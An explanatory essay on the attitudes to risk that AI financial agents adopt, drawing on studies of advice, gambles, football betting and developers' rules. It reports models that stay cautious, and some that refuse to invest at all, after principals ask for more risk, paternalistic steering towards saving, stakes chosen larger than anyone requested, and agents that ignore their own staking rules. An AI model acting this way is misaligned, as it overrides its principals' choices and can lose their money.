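A pension fund publishes its default, but the developer of an AI agent may never have chosen one. The agent still behaves as if it had some attitude to risk, which researchers have to infer from the advice it gives, the gambles it accepts or the bets it places. These methods don't always give the same result. Mikaelson and colleagues found GPT-5.6 close to risk-neutral when it chose between gambles, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, gives savers advice that would suit a fairly cautious person.

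### Advice for savers

The advice comes from *AI Financial Advice*, a study by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026). They asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to each write three prompts for an AI adviser. In the first, participants described their finances. In the second, they asked how much to spend over the coming year, and in the third, how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options.

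The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they picked prompts written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent the prompts to GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed the advice. The simulation then drew that year's pay rises, job losses and market returns at random.

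On average, GPT-5.2 recommended holding about 65% of savings in shares, and less after age 45. Nearly all of this went into diversified funds, with only a few per cent in single companies, gold or cryptocurrency. Almost everyone who followed the advice had a substantial savings buffer by age 30. Among the real respondents, by contrast, a third owned no shares, the others held about 40% of their financial wealth in shares, and more than 20% of every age group had less than $10,000. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's.

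GPT-5.2 usually recommended emergency savings without being asked. Only 6% of respondents mentioned them or anything similar, but 83% of the model's answers did. One typical answer suggested three to six months of essential expenses. Such savings do more to prevent ruin than holding slightly less in shares, because someone with six months' expenses in cash doesn't have to sell shares in a crash to pay the rent.

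GPT-5.2 was not as good at telling people when to use the buffer. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and following its advice meant cutting their spending by about half too, even if they had plenty of savings. An agent that protected an emergency fund this strictly would stop people from using it when they needed it.

### What the model assumes about risk

Most respondents told the model little about their risk preferences. Choukhmane and colleagues searched the prompts for terms such as "risk tolerance", "conservative" and "safer", and found that 43% of people had used at least one. The share who stated a real preference is probably lower, because the researchers' question mentioned "safer options" and some people may have repeated the word. Others only hinted at a preference, such as a 23-year-old who asked for "preferably slow gain", which suggests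 caution but doesn't indicate how much of a loss they could accept.

To summarise the advice, the researchers calculated what people with different values of γ would do in the same simulated economy and looked for the value that best matched the advice. They also estimated a discount factor, which measures how much someone values spending next year compared with spending this year.

| Prompts | Model | Implied γ | Implied discount factor |
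|---|---|---|---|
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.2 | 5.2 | 1.04 |
| Written by respondents | Gemini 3 Flash | 5.1 | 1.05 |
| Written by the researchers | GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 0.99 |

The last row comes closest to measuring a default. The prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest and included the client's age, income and savings, along with the expected returns on shares and safe assets, but it did not include the client's risk tolerance. The model gave advice that would suit someone with a γ of 4.7. On the example bets with a 60% chance of winning, such a person would stake about 4% of their bankroll, or roughly a fifth of the Kelly amount.

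A developer who copied the 65% allocation to shares into a trading agent couldn't expect the same caution, because the simulated people also had future wages and a state pension. These worked like a large, fairly safe investment outside the account, so someone with a γ of about 5 could reasonably keep most of their savings in shares. With no other income, the same person would want well under half in shares at the assumed returns.

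GPT-5.2's advice is much more cautious than Kelly betting, but following it would put 20 to 30 percentage points more of people's savings into shares than the share-owning respondents held. An agent that deferred to people's past behaviour would therefore take less risk than GPT-5.2 recommends. But people with no shares may have no money to invest or may never have learned how, so their past behaviour is uncertain evidence of what they want.

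The discount factors are stranger, because a value above 1 implies a preference for spending a given amount next year rather than this year, which few people have. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may be paternalistically steering people to save more than they would choose to. The estimate fell to just below 1 with the researchers' prompt, so the effect seems to depend a good deal on how the user asks.

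The advice also let the level of risk drift. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing mix alone. If someone has $65,000 in shares and $35,000 in cash, and the shares double, 79% of their money is then in shares. An agent that left the mix alone could end up taking considerably more risk than it started with, without anyone having decided that it should.

These results concern people who save for decades, and each piece of advice was a single answer of up to 200 words. An agent that trades every day might behave differently, even with the same model. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, published by MIT's business school, reports that the researchers have also run the study with GPT-5.6.

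### How wording and gender change the advice

A principal who says nothing about risk may still influence the agent's guess about their risk preference. In Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026), GPT-5.2 recommended about 3.5 percentage points less in shares in response to women's prompts than to men's. By age 60, this left the simulated women with about $60,000, or 4%, less than the men. Women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", and men more often used "portfolio", "strategy" and "crypto".

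To separate the effect of wording from that of stated gender, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. With either label, prompts written by women still led to 0.92 percentage points less in shares than prompts written by men. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the allocation by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

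The label has a small effect, $540 on savings of $100,000, but it shows that the model fills in a missing preference partly from the group a person belongs to. Choukhmane and colleagues can't tell whether this is a reasonable inference about women's finances and preferences or a stereotype from the training data. Even if it is accurate on average, it is a poor guide to an individual woman who has told the agent how much she earns and owes.

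Choukhmane told Vereckey that ideally a model would make such inferences explicit to users. Users could then correct a wrong guess before the agent acted on it. Disclosure would also expose defaults that people would reject if they knew the reason. Many women, for example, would object to an agent buying fewer shares for them because they are women.

People who scored low on a short financial literacy test got advice to hold about 2.4 percentage points less in shares. They may be the least likely to notice that the model has made an assumption about risk, or to know they could change it.

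### Training and caution

A model's attitude to risk can also change as a side effect of training it to behave well. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models five tests of risk preference and repeated each test 100 times per model. One test was the 0-to-10 question from Falk and colleagues' survey of 76 countries. In another, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it.

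In the second test, the best stake depends on how much wealth the $10 is part of. Each dollar staked earns about 16 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet all $10. A Kelly agent that treated the $10 as its whole bankroll would bet only about 60 cents. But if the $10 belonged to a principal with $1,000 in savings, even a principal with γ = 4 should want to bet all of it. Some models consistently bet everything, and others bet nothing or almost nothing.

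Each model was fairly consistent across tests and when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100. But models from the same family could differ a lot, so a developer who moves an agent to a newer model may unintentionally change the default for every user.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that models with better ratings for safety and ethics tended to be more cautious. To test whether one caused the other, they measured risk-taking in five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, before and after training them further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Some of the retrained models refused to invest at all.

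The extra caution persisted even when the researchers prompted the models to be more risk-loving. This is a more serious problem than a cautious default, because a principal can't override the caution if the agent doesn't respond to instructions. An agent that stays too cautious after its principal asks it to take more risk has, in effect, a fixed limit that nobody chose or disclosed.

Training also affected the models' forecasts. The researchers had models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict how much the companies would invest. Light or moderate training sometimes made the predictions more accurate, but heavier training led the models to underestimate how much companies planned to invest. Such a bias could make an agent cautious even if it followed the Kelly formula perfectly. If it thought the chance of winning the example bet was 55% instead of 60%, it would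 stake 10% of its money, accidentally betting half Kelly.

This is limited evidence about present-day agents. The researchers asked each model what it would do with its own imaginary money, and a model might act differently for a client. The five retrained models are also old, and the researchers' extra training only roughly imitated what developers do. GPT-5.6 presumably had a great deal of safety training, yet it was close to risk-neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests. So this kind of training can make models cautious, but evidently doesn't always do so.

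This caution isn't specific to ruin. Losing $10 ruins hardly anyone, and a model that refuses to risk $10 may still let its principal put their savings into one company if it doesn't recognise the danger.

### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they have to place bets themselves. Each agent received a bankroll and bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. It had decades of match results, detailed player statistics and the bookmakers' odds, and could write its own forecasting programs. The researchers ran five models five times each and reported the results scaled to a starting bankroll of £100,000.

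The agents in the experiment were told to maximise the long-run growth of the bankroll, a clear goal that implies Kelly betting. The experiment therefore shows how well they carried out that goal, but it can't show what an agent does when its principal states no preference.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8% | +34% | −33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | +22% | −45% |
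| GLM-5 | −52% | −14% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66% | +34% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −90% | −78% | −100% |

Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. These figures describe agents of early 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5%, so an agent had to forecast matches noticeably better than the market to break even. All five models forecast worse than the market on the bets they chose.

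Under the Kelly rule, an agent that can't beat the market should bet nothing. The test required at least one bet every matchday but allowed bets of a penny. The agents started with £220 and played 120 matchdays, so betting a penny each time could have lost them at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of their money. Even that loss would have been better than the average result of every model in the table.

In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent eventually judged from its results that it had no edge and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent reduced its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. Most agents made no such adjustment, and many never updated their forecasts with the results they received after each matchday.

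Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount helps an agent that has misjudged its edge, but the agent will still tend to lose money on a bad bet. Suppose a bet has a 50% chance of winning and pays a profit of 90p for every £1 staked, but an agent thinks the chance is 55%. At full Kelly, the agent would stake 5% of its bankroll on each bet, and after 200 bets it would typically have lost about half its money. At a quarter of Kelly, it would typically have lost about 13%.

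Many agents didn't apply the staking rule they discussed. Nearly all of them considered Kelly betting in their reasoning, but Grady and colleagues found no principled method of setting stakes in the actual bets in nine of the 25 runs. In seven, the agent wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function that staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, but it had trouble operating the betting tools and ended up accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

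A true Kelly agent hardly ever goes broke, so the six ruined runs point to failures of execution as well as bad forecasts. Developers who want growth-optimal betting as a default therefore can't assume that an agent told to bet half Kelly will do so. A limit outside the agent's control, such as the caps on trade size that Robinhood and Coinbase offer, would have blocked the bet on Burnley and Luton whatever the agent intended.

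Human forecasters didn't find the task easy either. A person with two years' experience of modelling football spent a week on it and made 5%, while a machine-learning researcher new to betting lost 4%. The football modeller placed only 39 bets all season, compared with an average of 115 for GPT-5.4 and 360 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The modeller's own probabilities still implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets. One season's results depend so much on luck that the ranking of the better models is uncertain, but luck alone can't explain why an agent would ignore its own staking rule.

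### When models choose their own stakes

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave language models $100 and a simulated slot machine on which they would lose 10% of each stake on average. The models could stop playing whenever they liked. Given those odds, a Kelly agent would have stopped at once, and so would a risk-neutral or cautious one. By contrast, a model could have good reasons to gamble in the gold-and-silver coin game that Jarne Ornia and colleagues used.

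When each bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0–3% of games. When they could choose their bet sizes, the rate rose to 5–72%, depending on the model. Part of the increase is arithmetic, since a player who can go broke on a single $100 bet would need at least ten losses at $10 each. But the models chose to make the larger bets, and nobody had asked them to take more risk.

The slot machine is an artificial setting, and a model may treat it as a game it is supposed to play. The result still counts against the idea that models avoid ruin unless told not to. It also suggests that capping stakes can prevent a good deal of harm without changing the model's attitude to risk.

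### Asking, inferring and offering presets

A developer who doesn't want to rely on whatever attitude to risk the model happens to have could set one default for everyone. Alternatively, the developer could ask each principal for their preference, infer it from their past choices, or offer a few ready-made settings.

The betting example gives a rough estimate of the value of asking. If the agent has ten bets to make, would use half Kelly without asking, and has a principal who is equally likely to have a γ of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, learning the principal's γ is worth about 10% of the starting bankroll on average. Most of that value arises because the boldest principals would want to stake much more. Asking would therefore be worth about £2 on a bankroll of £20, which may not justify the interruption, but about £2,000 on a bankroll of £20,000.

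People's answers about their attitude to risk may be unreliable. An agent would probably get more reliable answers by asking about the principal's circumstances, such as whether they need the money for rent and by when. Those answers also do more to prevent ruin, because an agent that knows only the principal's risk aversion, γ, doesn't know that the rent will take most of the budget.

An agent can infer a preference without taking up the principal's time, and one with access to bank statements and emails may have plenty of evidence. But people's past choices reflect a lack of better options as well as what they want, and they include mistakes like those of the finance students who bet everything on a biased coin. An agent may also rely on a weak clue when it has no better one, as GPT-5.2's response to the word "woman" shows. The principal is also less likely to correct an inference than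 an answer they remember giving.

Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer presets, mainly because the available evidence about one person's attitude to risk is usually too noisy to support a precise setting. It can still be good enough to place the person in a broad group. Different tests of risk preference often give different results for the same person, and choices between artificial gambles can be poor predictors of what people do with real money. An agent that tried to learn an exact risk function from a few such choices could fit the noise.

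Presets also have practical advantages. A developer can thoroughly test three or four versions of an agent before release, but not a million individually tuned ones. It can also describe each version by its results, such as how often the agent is likely to lose half the money. Most of the benefit may come from the first few settings. In the example above, two presets that staked 5% and 20% would capture about 60% of the value of knowing each principal's γ exactly, if each principal picked the better one for them.

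That condition is hard to meet. Few of Nest's members ever leave its default funds, and users of AI agents may be no more active. If the agent makes people choose before it starts, they may click on the middle option without thinking. If it doesn't, the developer still needs a default for those who never choose. Presets also describe general attitudes, so a "balanced" agent would still need to find out whether its principal has money that the agent must not lose.

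### Developers' published rules

Some of the general rules AI developers publish for their models' behavior are relevant to an agent that doesn't know how much risk to take. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that is unsure what the user wants should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against the downsides of asking. When it acts in the outside world, it should lean towards caution and try to limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

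Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Claude should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. On long tasks, where waiting can waste a lot of time, it should look for ways to ask someone a question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, while it keeps working. A trading agent could follow this advice overnight by making only small bets until its principal replies.

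Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around its rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the article was published, and intends a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

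Rules like OpenAI's and Anthropic's deal fairly well with a single drastic act. An agent about to stake its principal's whole account on one bet should stop and ask. The rules give less help with a series of smaller bets. Money lost on a bet is gone, so an agent that asked before risking any irreversible loss would have to ask before every trade. If it asked only before bets that looked drastic on their own, it might stake 40% of its bankroll each time without ever asking, and six losses in a row would leave it with less than 5% of the money. To catch this, the agent would also have to ask when its total losses reached a limit set by the developer or the principal.
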